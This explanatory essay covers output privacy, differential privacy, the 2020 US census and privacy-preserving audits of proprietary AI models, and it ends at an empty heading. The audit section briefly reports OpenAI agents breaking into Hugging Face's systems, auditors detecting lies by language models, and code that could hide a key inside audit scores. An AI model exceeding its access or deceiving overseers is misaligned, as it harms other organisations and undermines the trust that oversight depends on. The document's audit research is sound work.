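# Output Privacy in the Structured Transparency Framework

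## What output privacy means and how it differs from the other components

Output privacy limits how much the result of a computation reveals about the data that went into it. If a statistics office publishes average incomes by district, the figures have output privacy to the extent that nobody can use them to work out a particular household's income. Output privacy matters wherever one party holds sensitive data and another wants to learn something from it, as in medical research, the census and, more recently, the outside scrutiny of AI companies.

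Output privacy is one of five components of structured transparency, a framework for controlling how information flows from those who supply it, through any computation, to those who receive the result. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), by Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, set out the framework, whose name the engineer Eric Drexler proposed. Its five authors worked at the University of Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. The paper argues that a society can analyse sensitive data and still keep it private, as some old practices already do. A secret ballot produces a count without revealing how anyone voted, and a bomb-sniffing dog can clear a bag without anyone seeing what else is inside. The paper defines a system as having structured transparency to the extent that it enforces a rule, chosen in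 advance, about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with it.

### Why information is hard to control

Much of the difficulty comes from the copy problem. Someone who hands over a copy of a file loses technical control over it. The law may punish misuse afterwards, but nothing in the file prevents it.

The bundling problem makes this worse. A bartender who checks a driver's licence only needs to know whether the customer is old enough, but also sees the customer's name and home address. The example recurs in OpenMined's *Limitations of Information Flows*, along with the obvious fix, a card that reads only "greater than 18", though the bartender would have no way to verify it.

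An overseer could watch the recipient, but the overseer would then see everything, so somebody would have to watch the overseer. This is called the recursive oversight problem. OpenMined gives the example of a student who works on medical records. The supervisor can keep the records on their own machine and watch the student, but then the supervisor can misuse the records, so the university has to watch the supervisor.

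The 2024 revision of Trask and colleagues' paper treats the copy problem as the root problem and the others as aggravating it. It also includes an edit problem: whoever stores a piece of information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) had already described this problem. The revision adds that a collaboration of n parties has n(n − 1) data-sharing relationships to settle, so ten parties have ninety.

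How much these issues matter depends on the kind of flow. In a messaging flow, information goes from a sender to a receiver, and a sealed envelope or an encrypted chat provides most of the protection needed. In a service provider flow, an outside party computes something and returns the result to the owner of the data, as when a cloud program translates a document. In an aggregation flow, the party that runs the computation wants to learn something for itself, such as a trend across thousands of people or a single rare case among them.

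Output privacy matters mainly when inputs from different parties are aggregated. Someone who sends off a document for translation already knows what it contains, so the Open University's *Structured Transparency* treats output privacy as unnecessary when the same person supplies the input and receives the output. This holds only if the provider contributes nothing secret of its own. When an AI company uses a proprietary model to answer an auditor's queries, the company is also a contributor, and the answers may reveal something about the model.

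### The five components

Trask and colleagues use a letter to explain the components. The envelope stands for input privacy, which prevents those who carry out a computation from seeing the data they process, just as the postal service moves a letter without reading it. Output privacy is like leaving information out of the letter so that the reader cannot deduce it. The signature stands for input verification, which lets the recipient check where the data came from. A wax seal stands for output verification, which lets the recipient check that someone ran the agreed computation. A safe whose combination only the recipient knows stands for flow governance, which is control over who may approve or change the information flow.

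The letter analogy is weakest for output privacy because a letter-writer chooses every word, whereas someone whose record goes into a national average neither writes the average nor sees it before release. The analogy also makes input and output verification hard to tell apart, since posting a letter involves almost no computation to check. A tax auditor who examines a company's payments to its staff better illustrates output verification, and the authors also use that example.

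The structured transparency framework defines output privacy from two sides. A recipient can read the result of a flow without being able to "infer further information about the input". A contributor can supply data without worrying that somebody will later reverse engineer the result to learn about that data. The limit on recipients can help them get access, even though few would mind learning more than they asked for. A hospital, for example, can more safely agree to a researcher's request if the researcher cannot reconstruct patient records.

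Input privacy and output privacy are easy to confuse because both protect the people who supply data. Input privacy protects them from the parties that do the computing, while output privacy protects them from whoever receives the answer.

### Why hiding the inputs is not enough

Ten employees of a firm earn 50,000 a year on average. One of them leaves, and the other nine average 48,000. Anyone who sees both figures can do the subtraction:

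10 × 50,000 − 9 × 48,000 = 500,000 − 432,000 = 68,000

The leaver earned 68,000.

Now suppose the firm computes both averages on data that nobody can read. One method is secret sharing, in which each employee splits their salary into two random-looking numbers that add up to it and sends one to each of two servers. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency* uses the example of 5, which can be split into −1 and 6 or into 582 and −577. Each server adds up the numbers it holds. Only these totals are combined, and their sum divided by ten is the average. Neither server sees anyone's salary. But both averages are still exact, so the subtraction still works.

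Baccarini, Blanton and Zou explain in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (2022) that a computation can meet the standard cryptographic definition of security even if its output reveals private inputs. The definition requires that participants learn nothing except the output and whatever they can deduce from it and their own input, but it doesn't limit how much they can deduce. For example, when two people securely compute the average of their salaries, each can work out the other's exact salary.

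A common remedy is to require a minimum number of contributors. For a study of the gender pay gap in Boston, which ran several times between 2015 and 2017, the designers recommended at least five. Baccarini and colleagues measured how much protection such a minimum gives, using entropy, a measure of how uncertain an observer remains about a value, and a log-normal distribution, the skewed curve that researchers typically use to model salaries. With at least five contributors besides the target and the attacker, releasing one average reduced the entropy of the target's salary by less than 5%. Limiting the loss to 1% required 24. These losses are small, but they are averages over the whole range of salaries. Running the computation twice on overlapping groups leaked more, whether the target took part in one run or both, and the leak was smallest when half the contributors changed between runs.

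The ten-employee example is at the other extreme, because the two groups differ only by the person exposed. Both averages cover at least nine people, so a five-person minimum would have allowed them. Rounding helps a little, but if the firm publishes to the nearest hundred, the same subtraction still places the salary between 67,050 and 68,950. A minimum group size also gives no protection if most of the participants are invented. OpenMined describes a survey organiser who makes up the answers of the other 999 participants, then subtracts them from the total to recover the one real answer. Minimum group sizes and rounding are heuristic protections, meaning they come with no proved bound on what leaks across everything a firm may publish.

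### How much may a result reveal?

Read literally, the requirement that a recipient infer no "further information" forbids nearly every output. From the first average alone, 50,000 for ten people, a reader can infer that no employee earns more than 500,000, which is further information about the input even if nobody cares about it.

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed an equally strict condition: access to a statistical database should teach nobody anything about an individual that they could not have learned without it. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) restates the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork's result that any release that carries information about the data violates this condition for someone with the right background knowledge.

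The background knowledge can be ordinary. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who everybody knows eats a lot of chocolate. When an anonymised database shows a correlation between eating a lot of chocolate and heart attacks, her acquaintances learn something about her health. They learn this even if the database has no record of her, so deleting or encrypting her data would not prevent it.

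Dwork's own example was the height of the radio presenter Terry Gross. Someone who knows only that Gross is two inches shorter than some average can work out her height once a database reveals that average. *Inferential or Differential* (2012) objects that, to a human observer, how far a person departs from the average is already a disclosure, whatever the average turns out to be, so it is odd to blame the database. The objection has some force against that example, but it does not apply to Alice's case, since hardly anyone would call a taste for chocolate a medical secret.

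Watson also cites Dalenius's distinction between three kinds of disclosure, which helps sort these cases. Identity disclosure links a record to a person. Attribute disclosure reveals a new fact about someone, as the two averages did with the leaver's salary. Inferential disclosure lets an observer guess a characteristic more accurately than before, as happened to Alice, but this is also roughly the purpose of medical research. A usable notion of output privacy has to prevent the disclosure of the salary while still allowing the finding about chocolate to be released.

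Output privacy needs a measure of leakage and a limit on it. A 2023 UN handbook on privacy-preserving computation, to which Trask contributed, provides for both. It requires that leakage be measured and controlled, and that published results contain no identifiable input data "beyond what is allowable by Input Parties", the people or organisations that supply the data. Dwork proposed a relative standard. In a passage quoted in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017), she asks only that any given disclosure be about as likely whether or not the person takes part. This is the idea behind differential privacy, the main technical tool for output privacy. Trask and colleagues credit it with strict upper bounds on the chance of reverse engineering a data point. That guarantee is weaker than their own definition of output privacy, but better because it is achievable.

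The paper's appendix gives an example of a limit on what an output reveals. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people discussed apps that would keep infected visitors out of nursing homes. Anyone turned away would be exposed in front of the queue, and people suspected of carrying the virus had already been assaulted. Without endorsing such apps, the appendix suggests refusing healthy visitors too, often enough that nine in ten refusals are false, and sending everyone refused back to their car to run the app again. If one visitor in a hundred is infected, a refusal raises an onlooker's estimate of the chance that the visitor is infected from 1% to 10%. This still leaks information, and someone has to decide whether 10% is low enough. An onlooker who waits to see who returns from the car park will learn much more.

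### Redaction and anonymisation

Older practice relied on redaction, which meant deleting the sensitive parts, releasing the rest, and threatening legal action against anyone who tried to recover what was missing. This can work when the secret is in its own field, as when a hospital strips names and social security numbers from a table. An MRI image has no separate field for personal information, and Trask and colleagues point to the difficulty of removing that information without corrupting what cancer researchers need. The bundling problem occurs within a single image here, because the anatomy that distinguishes one patient from another is also the anatomy the researchers want to study.

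Tables fail in a different way, because even after the names are removed, the remaining columns can single a person out in combination. Watson mentions zip code, birth date and gender. An attacker can then identify the person using another source that has both those columns and the names. Netflix removed the usernames from a set of film ratings before releasing it for a machine-learning competition, but many of the same people had rated films on IMDb, a public film database, at around the same times. OpenMined recounts that researchers at the University of Texas matched the two datasets and identified some of the users. Netflix could not have found this risk by inspecting its own file alone, because the risk also depended on IMDb's data. A file that is safe on the day of its release can become unsafe a year later if another organisation publishes data that can be matched to it.

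Nor would the most careful redaction have helped the employee who left the firm. The firm never published a record of any kind.

### Means and ends

Trask and colleagues distinguish the ends of an information flow, meaning what it should allow, from the means of achieving them. Measures, limits and the tools that enforce those limits are all means. In an election, for example, the designers first decide that the public should know the true count and that nobody should know how anyone else voted. Then they look for ballots and booths that achieve this. Their paper is almost entirely about means.

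For its goals, the structured transparency framework draws on contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. *Syft 0.5* (2021), a paper on OpenMined's software, presents structured transparency as an extension of that theory. Older accounts treated privacy as control over information or as restricted access to it. Nissenbaum defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, where the norms of a particular context determine what is appropriate. For example, a patient can tell a doctor about a drinking problem without any loss of privacy, but if the same statement reaches the patient's employer, it violates the norms of medicine. These norms can be revised. When a new system breaks with an established norm, the test is whether the change serves the purposes and values of that context.

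Output privacy does not prevent a company from using what it learns to harm the people whose data it analyzed. Trask and colleagues give the example of a malevolent company that trains an algorithm on its users' online activity, keeps the data encrypted throughout, and applies differential privacy so that nobody can recover an individual's data. The company then uses what it has learned to manipulate those same users. Trask and colleagues call their tools "morally agnostic" and say that one must always ask for whom a flow is ideal.

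A result with good output privacy still lets the recipient learn the general pattern, which may be all a manipulator needs, so the problem is not limited to rare abuses. The Open University therefore tells its students to consider whether the information flow itself is ethical, whatever tools protect it.

Setting the limit on leakage is also a decision about goals. The UN handbook assigns that decision to those who supply the data. In the manipulation case, the users supplied all of the data, but the mathematics did not require the company to ask them about the limit.

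## How differential privacy limits what a result reveals

Dwork's relative standard compares what happens if a person takes part with what happens if they do not. Differential privacy turns that comparison into a rule about probabilities, so the result must be partly random. Typically the holder of the data, called the curator, computes the true answer, adds random noise to it and releases only the noisy answer.

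Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if they differ by the addition or removal of one record. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. The bound applies in both directions because either dataset can be D. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, and at ε = 0.5 it is about 1.65. If ε and δ were both 0, every result would be equally probable whatever the data, so nobody could learn anything about the data from the results.

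Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced the version without δ in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), under the name ε-indistinguishability. In their definition, neighbouring datasets differ in the content of one record rather than in whether it is present, a distinction that matters little for most of what follows.

The δ allows for rare failures of the privacy guarantee. *Designing Statistical Privacy For Your Data* gives the example of a single bit, 1 if Bob has cancer and 0 if not, released with noise from a standard bell curve. If the result happens to be 10, it is about 13,000 times likelier under a 1 than under a 0, which all but reveals that Bob has cancer. A result that extreme almost never occurs, and a curator may tolerate the risk in return for more accurate data. But δ has to be very small. With 1,000 records and δ = 0.001, a curator could publish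 one person's full record, picked at random, and still satisfy the definition.

### Sensitivity and noise

How much noise a result needs depends on how far one record can move it. Dwork and colleagues call this the sensitivity of the function f that the curator computes:

S(f) = the largest value of |f(D) − f(D′)| over all neighbours D and D′

A count has sensitivity 1 because one person changes it by at most one. The Laplace mechanism adds noise y with a probability density proportional to e^(−|y|/b), which peaks sharply at zero and has tails on both sides. The mechanism sets the scale b to S(f)/ε.

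Suppose a clinic has 40 patients with some illness and publishes that count with Laplace noise, using ε = 0.5. The noise has a scale of 1/0.5 = 2 and a standard deviation √2 times larger, about 2.8. The 2006 paper mistakenly equates the two. The published count falls within 6 of the true count about 95% of the time.

If the clinic publishes 43 with all 40 patients in the data, the noise is 3, which has a density proportional to e^(−3/2). Without one of those patients, the true count would be 39 and the noise would have to be 4, which has a density proportional to e^(−4/2). The first density is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times the second, and no other published figure would give a larger ratio.

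The same factor limits what an observer can conclude. If an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular person is among the patients, the odds are 1 to 9. The published figure can multiply or divide those odds by at most 1.65, so the observer's new estimate will be between about 6.3% and 15.5%.

Salaries are harder to protect. If the firm in the earlier example caps salaries at 200,000 for the calculation, one employee can change the total by up to 200,000, and ε = 0.5 requires noise of scale 400,000. Dividing by ten employees gives an error of around 40,000 on an average of 50,000. This noise protects the leaver's salary but makes the average useless. With 10,000 employees, the same noise would change the average by about 40. The noise added to the total depends only on ε and the sensitivity, so averages are accurate for large groups but not for small ones.

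### What happens after the release

Nobody can weaken the guarantee by working on the published result. This property, called post-processing, covers rounding the figure, feeding it into another model, or attacking it with a faster computer ten years later, provided nobody goes back to the original data. It also covers comparison with other datasets, such as the IMDb ratings that researchers used to identify Netflix users. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, point out that under differential privacy those ratings would help an attacker no more against someone in the Netflix data than against someone outside it. The curator must keep the random draws secret but does not need to hide the method. *Designing Statistical Privacy For Your Data* recommends publishing the method, because analysts cannot draw valid conclusions from noisy figures without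 knowing how the noise was added.

Further releases from the same data weaken the privacy guarantee. Under basic composition, releases with parameters ε₁, ε₂ and so on together satisfy differential privacy with the sum of those parameters. Dwork and colleagues describe a series of queries as spending a "privacy budget".

If the clinic publishes twenty counts that may all include the same person, each at ε = 0.5, the total is ε = 10. The factor e^10 is about 22,000, so the observer who started at 10% could reach 99.96%, which makes the bound almost worthless. This is a worst case, but an attacker can get much of the way there if all twenty releases are of the same count, because averaging them cuts the standard deviation from 2.8 to about 0.6. To keep the total at 0.5, the clinic would have to give each count an ε of 0.025 and add noise of scale 40, as large as the count itself.

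Careful design can get more results from the same privacy budget. If the clinic splits its patients into twenty age bands, each patient appears in only one, so adding noise of scale 2 to every band's count still gives ε = 0.5 in total. Dwork and colleagues showed that the noise in each cell of such a table need not grow with the number of cells.

Heuristic protections don't combine this predictably. K-anonymity, for example, requires every record in a table to share its identifying details with at least k − 1 others. The curator usually achieves this by cutting digits from postcodes or grouping ages into ranges. *Designing Statistical Privacy For Your Data* describes two hypothetical hospitals that each publish such a table. Alice knows that her neighbour Bob went to both for the same condition. Only one diagnosis appears in both tables among the records that match his details, so she learns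 that he had a stroke.

Exact figures released alongside noisy ones can also undo the protection. The article describes a table of k counts, each with Laplace noise added, released with the exact sum of every adjacent pair. An attacker can add and subtract those sums to turn the k noisy counts into k separate estimates of the first count, then average them. With 100 counts at ε = 0.5, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the estimate from 2.8 to under 0.3. That is usually enough to recover the first count exactly, and the attacker can then use the sums to work out all the others.

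Every method has some limit of this kind, because overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy. Dwork and Roth call this the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery. A curator who does not keep a privacy budget is still subject to the limit, but does not know how close it is.

### Groups and the unit of privacy

The guarantee for one record extends to a group of records, but it weakens as the group grows. Removing a family of four from a dataset takes four steps between neighbouring datasets, and each step can multiply a probability by up to e^ε. For a group of k records, the factor is therefore e^(kε). At ε = 0.5, the factor for a family of four is e², or about 7.4.

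This also qualifies the 15.5% figure, which assumes that the observer can't infer anything from one person's presence about who else is in the dataset. If the observer knows that the family would have joined together or not at all, a 10% suspicion could rise to about 45%.

Dwork and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that useful results must leak something. With 1,000 records and an ε of 0.0001, even replacing every record changes the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^0.1, about 1.1. Any two datasets of that size would then produce nearly the same results, so the results would be useless. Cryptographers normally want leakage too small to matter, but differential privacy needs leakage that is small for each person and large enough to matter across the whole dataset.

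The unit of privacy is what counts as one record, and an ε means little without it. If the unit is one chatbot conversation and ε = 0.5, someone who contributed thirty conversations has a guarantee of only ε = 15. A curator can make the person the unit, usually by capping how many conversations each person contributes, but this requires adding more noise or discarding data. Protecting a secret that appears throughout a company's records requires making the company the unit.

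### What an observer can still learn

Differential privacy bounds how much a result can change an observer's odds, so the final probability also depends on where the observer started. Someone who was already 90% sure that a person was in the clinic's data could reach about 94% at ε = 0.5. No choice of ε guarantees that an observer will end up below, say, 20%. Trask and colleagues therefore put it too strongly when they write that differential privacy and related tools provide "strict upper bounds on the likelihood" that someone could reverse-engineer a data point.

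The bound also does not cover everything an observer may learn about a person. Dwork and Roth give an example much like Alice and her chocolate. A study shows that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer that knows a man smokes raises his premiums. The study would have reached the same conclusion without him, so in their view it did not leak his information.

I think most people would accept that for one smoker. It is less comfortable for smokers as a group.

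If all of them had stayed out, there would have been no finding and no higher premiums. The guarantee limits only the difference that one person's presence or absence makes, so it gives little protection to a large group that a study affects together.

Dwork's impossibility result shows that no better mechanism would close this gap. Any database that teaches its readers something they could not have guessed can expose a private fact about someone if an attacker already holds that fact in encrypted form and the published answer is the key. The attacker can decrypt the fact once the answer is released, even if the victim is not in the database. Terry Gross's height was an everyday example, with the published average as the key.

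Trask and colleagues' claim would be more accurate if it said that differential privacy limits how much a person's own record can add to what others learn about them. Even that holds only for the released result. *Designing Statistical Privacy For Your Data* describes a program that always outputs 1, but takes a day to do so if Bob is in the data and answers at once if he is not. The output reveals nothing, but anyone who sees how long the program takes can tell whether Bob is in the data. Ordinary computer arithmetic can also leak information, because the last digits of a noisy number may reveal something about the true one.

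### Who sees the raw data

Trask and colleagues also write that, with differential privacy, an aggregation flow can yield insights "without ever observing individuals' data in detail". This is true of the people who receive the results, but not of the curator in the standard set-up, known as the central model. Dwork and colleagues assume a "trusted server" that holds every record and adds the noise at the end. An employee with access to that server, or a thief who breaks into it, can read every record, however small ε is.

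The local model removes the need for a trusted server. Each person adds noise to their own answer before sending it, as in randomised response, an old survey technique. For a yes-or-no question at ε = 0.5, each person gives the true answer with probability e^0.5/(1 + e^0.5), about 62%, and the false one otherwise. A single answer reveals little, but an analyst who knows this probability can correct for the noise when estimating the share of the whole group whose true answer is yes.

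The local model is much less accurate than the central model. If 40 people out of 1,000 have an illness, the central estimate of that count has a standard deviation of 2.8. The local estimate has a standard deviation of about 63, which is too large to distinguish 40 cases from none.

Input privacy can preserve the smaller error. With secret sharing, or inside a secure enclave (isolated hardware that runs approved code on hidden data), the computation can add the noise before anyone sees the total. Contributors cannot tell from a single published number, such as 43, whether the noise was added, so they have to trust that it was or use output verification to check.

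### The 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau applied the central model to a whole country. Federal law requires it to keep people anonymous in its statistics, and John Abowd, then its chief scientist, led the move to differential privacy for the 2020 count. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that the Bureau made the change because faster computers and wider access to voter lists and commercial data had made it easier to identify people in supposedly anonymous figures. The Bureau added noise to the detailed figures that states use to draw voting districts, but not to the state totals used to allocate seats in Congress.

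The Bureau set a total ε of 19.61 for those redistricting figures, with 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units. This bound is extremely loose, since e^19.61 is about 330 million. *Designing Statistical Privacy For Your Data* suggests judging ε by how often the most revealing permitted mechanism would give a true answer to a question about one person. The answer would be true 52.5% of the time at ε = 0.1, and false only about three times in a billion at ε = 19.61.

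The total somewhat overstates the danger, because it covers every table at every level from the nation down to the block, and each table used only part of it. An attacker would have to combine all the tables to approach the worst case. Still, whatever protection the 2020 figures gave in practice came mostly from the difficulty of doing this, and little from the formal guarantee.

Even at that ε, the noise was a problem for small areas. An error of five people is negligible in a county of 50,000 but is an eighth of the population of a block of 40. Correcting the noisy figures can also introduce bias. A published head count cannot be negative, but if nobody from some group lives on a block, Laplace noise gives a negative figure half the time. Setting those figures to zero does not weaken the privacy guarantee, but it leaves only the errors that add people. With noise of scale 2, the group's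 count on such blocks would be one person too high on average.

Early tests alarmed many users of the data, and Republican officials in Alabama sued to block the method. The case was dropped, and mapmakers across the country drew districts from the noisy figures. The data were therefore usable for redistricting, though that is little evidence of their accuracy for any one block. In 2025 America First Legal, a conservative law group, sued to force the release of new 2020 results. A court ruled that the suit came too late, and the group has refiled it to challenge another of the Bureau's techniques.

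The critics won a larger victory on 4 June 2026, when the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned "noise infusion" from all statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The order makes coarsening, such as rounding or wider age ranges, the preferred method and allows the agencies to withhold figures as a last resort. According to The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026), the Census Bureau's leaders read the ban as covering both formally private methods and data swapping, an older technique that exchanges records between areas.

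The Census Bureau now defends the change in *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), citing concerns that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. But rounding has no finite ε. If the Bureau rounds to the nearest ten, a count of 44 becomes 40 and a count of 45 becomes 50, so an observer who knows about 44 residents can tell for certain whether there is a 45th. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, write that the order moves practice closer to the standards of the 1980 census. The Bureau had called those standards insufficient after it reconstructed records and identified people in simulated attacks.

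The Bureau will probably have to publish much less data to make coarsening safe. Abowd told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that the 2030 redistricting data will need a complete redesign and that most mapmakers would find heavily coarsened figures unusable. He built the system that the order abolishes, so he is hardly neutral, but Bureau officials concede part of his point. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, citing attendees' notes from an August 2026 conference session, reports that officials expected to withdraw entire datasets. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports from the same session that the Bureau is not discontinuing any data products. Both reports could be right if a product survives with fewer tables.

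The Bureau currently cannot use differential privacy for the 2030 census. It plans to release a demonstration product for public comment in mid-2027, and the 2020 figures will not change. A new administration could revoke the order before the count. In October 2026, introducing a Harvard panel that included Dwork, Hardy (2026) still listed privacy protection in *Counted* among the disputed changes for 2030.

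### Who chooses ε

Dwork and colleagues describe ε as "a parameter chosen by policy", whereas sensitivity follows from the analyst's question. In the census, a smaller ε protects respondents more but makes a small town's count less accurate, and both effects often fall on the same people. One Bureau official at the August session said that small groups are the hardest to protect and also "the ones who get hurt the most by disclosure avoidance". No theorem determines how to weigh the harm of disclosure against the harm of an inaccurate count.

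The choice therefore belongs to flow governance. Somebody has to set the total privacy budget, choose the unit of privacy, divide the budget among competing users, refuse requests once it runs out, and decide who can overrule those choices. For the 2020 census, the Bureau set ε itself after publishing test data and hearing objections. The people who answered the census had little say in that decision. They had no say in 2026, when the department above the Bureau removed the method altogether through an internal order that required no public notice or comment.

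## Auditing proprietary AI models

A company that lets outsiders test its AI model has a different kind of secret from a household in a census. Its main secret is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, because anyone with a copy of the weights has the model.

Bluemke and colleagues proposed in 2023 that AI companies use the tools of structured transparency to let outside researchers check their models for bias or dangerous capabilities without releasing the models. Competitors could copy a released model, and nobody could withdraw it. Input privacy would let researchers run agreed computations on a model that they never hold. Input verification would show them which version they had tested, and output verification would show that the company had run their code unaltered. Flow governance could require several parties to approve access to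 a sensitive model. Bluemke and colleagues write that with output privacy, model owners "could prevent reverse engineering the model via computation output".

That last claim is doubtful. One passage of the paper suggests using encryption for this purpose, but encryption does not limit what the result itself reveals. Differential privacy does, but it can protect only the people in a dataset, not the model.

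### Noise cannot hide a whole model

Differential privacy protects one record at a time, so hiding a model requires treating the whole model as a single record. The dataset then contains only that record, and each neighbouring dataset contains a different model the company might have had instead.

Suppose an auditor measures how often a model refuses dangerous requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. One model might score 0 and another 1, so the sensitivity is 1. At ε = 1, the Laplace mechanism adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is larger than the whole scale. If the true score is 0.9, the published figure will fall below 0 or above 1 about two-thirds of the time.

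A better mechanism would not help, because the definition of differential privacy prevents any result from revealing much about the model, including the property the audit is meant to measure. At ε = 1, no result may be more than 2.72 times as likely under one model as under another. An auditor who initially considers it equally likely that a model always refuses or never refuses can end up at most 73% sure of either. Repeating the test only uses more of the privacy budget. To reduce the standard deviation of the noise to one percentage point, the company would need an ε of about 141, and a bound of e^141 protects nothing.

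Adding noise barely reduces a score's accuracy when each record has little effect on the score. If a test has n questions, each marked right or wrong, replacing one question changes the average by at most 1/n. With 1,000 questions and ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.14 percentage points, and readers of the score could learn very little about how the model did on any one question. The same arithmetic applies to a log of 1,000 users with one record each. But because the noise is so small, readers would still learn almost as much about the model as they would without it.

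*Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) proposes an audit that protects users' privacy and the platform's algorithm in separate ways. The auditor sends a social media platform a trial advert and a list of users whose demographic group the auditor knows. The platform's algorithm scores how relevant the advert is to each user, and the platform adds noise to the scores before returning them. The auditor then compares the scores across groups. For one test of bias in job adverts, Imana et al. calculate that the noise multiplies the required sample size by about four, and by at most 6.34. The noise protects the users, but the algorithm stays secret only because the platform never hands over its code, training data or weights.

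A company could also train the model with differential privacy, treating each training document as one record. Every later audit result would keep that protection, because post-processing preserves differential privacy. This would protect whoever the documents are about, but it would not stop a competitor from copying the model's behaviour.

### How much information a result can carry

A company can limit what an audit leaks about its model by restricting the size of the result. A score out of 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most log₂(1,001), or about 10 bits of information. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit. A model with a billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 billion bits, so even if every score revealed 10 new bits of the weights, an attacker would need about 1.6 billion scores to rebuild the model.

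Other outputs, such as a language model's token probabilities, are much larger. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) it might produce next. With 100,000 possible tokens and 16 bits per probability, a single step outputs 1.6 million bits. Because the probabilities depend on one another, they contain less information than that, but still far more than a score. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could use this kind of access to work out undisclosed details of commercial models, such as the size of an internal layer.

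Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, cite that attack but still think evaluators should get the probabilities, because without them evaluators must run the same question many times to get a reliable average. They would manage the risk through contracts and perhaps software that recognises the query patterns an attack requires.

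Plain text reveals less per query, but the information accumulates over many queries. Competitors can train their own model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) mentions distillation among the things outsiders can do with only ordinary access to a model. A cap on queries limits the total revealed, but an auditor with too few queries may miss rare failures.

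Unlike the protection from a minimum group size, the bit count is a proven bound, but it limits only the amount of information, not its importance. If the auditor writes the code, a "score" of 417 might encode something unrelated to the test, and 26 such scores could hold a 256-bit encryption key. Somebody therefore has to check what the code computes as well as the length of its output.

An audit can examine a model in depth while releasing little information about it. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying each auditor's size, number of queries and access to the target model. For estimating bias in simple classifiers, extra queries and computing power helped more than extra access. Access was decisive for catching a developer who reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Seeing one hidden layer, a stage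 of the model's internal calculations, was crucial for detecting lies by four large language models, but seeing more was not. An auditor's code could read hidden layers inside a secure enclave and release only a verdict.

### Approval by the owner

In OpenMined's tutorial *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, the company that owns the model puts the real data on a server, along with a mock version that has the same structure but invented values. The auditor writes code against the mock version and submits it. The company manually reviews the code, runs it on the real data, and looks at the result before deciding whether to release it. The data are a log of prompts and responses from GPT-2, an old language model, and the code measures how toxic the responses are.

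The French video platform Dailymotion tried this procedure in 2023 with the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments and companies formed after the 2019 terrorist attack on two mosques in New Zealand. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) recounts that outside researchers proposed code to test whether Dailymotion's algorithms favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion approved the code, and the researchers found no disproportionate promotion of highly suggestive content. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* adds that 10% of the videos received 75% of the recommendations.

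Accounts conflict on whether Dailymotion added noise. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study on the UK government's website, describes the queries at both Dailymotion and LinkedIn, which took part in the same project, as differentially private. OpenMined's summary also lists differential privacy as a tool of the whole project. But *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) reports that LinkedIn required differential privacy, while Dailymotion instead had its data governance team approve each query by hand. OpenDP, the project whose software supplied the noise, confirms that LinkedIn required differential privacy and describes no noise at Dailymotion. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* is probably right, so Dailymotion most likely released exact figures.

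If so, its users depended on the reviewers. A reviewer can spot code that prints out someone's viewing history, but to catch a subtraction like the one that exposed the leaver's salary, the reviewer would have to compare each request with every earlier one. The noise LinkedIn added protected against this risk within the limits of its privacy budget. Its dataset had about 70 million rows, each recording the top post in one user's feed in one session. A frequent user would appear in many rows, so their protection would depend on whether the privacy guarantee applied to each row or to each person.

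Neither company used noise to hide its algorithm. How the algorithm distributed content was the very thing the researchers had come to find out.

Approval also gives the audited company a veto. Beers and Toner note that owners could refuse any research question in all of OpenMined's deployments to that point, and they suggest that legislation compel companies to accept important ones. An owner who sees each result before release can also hold back the embarrassing ones. The same problem can also arise in audits that don't use OpenMined's software. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public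 from their report. Those rules protected the company's secrets, but they also let it choose which of its failures to withhold.

### The evaluator's secrets

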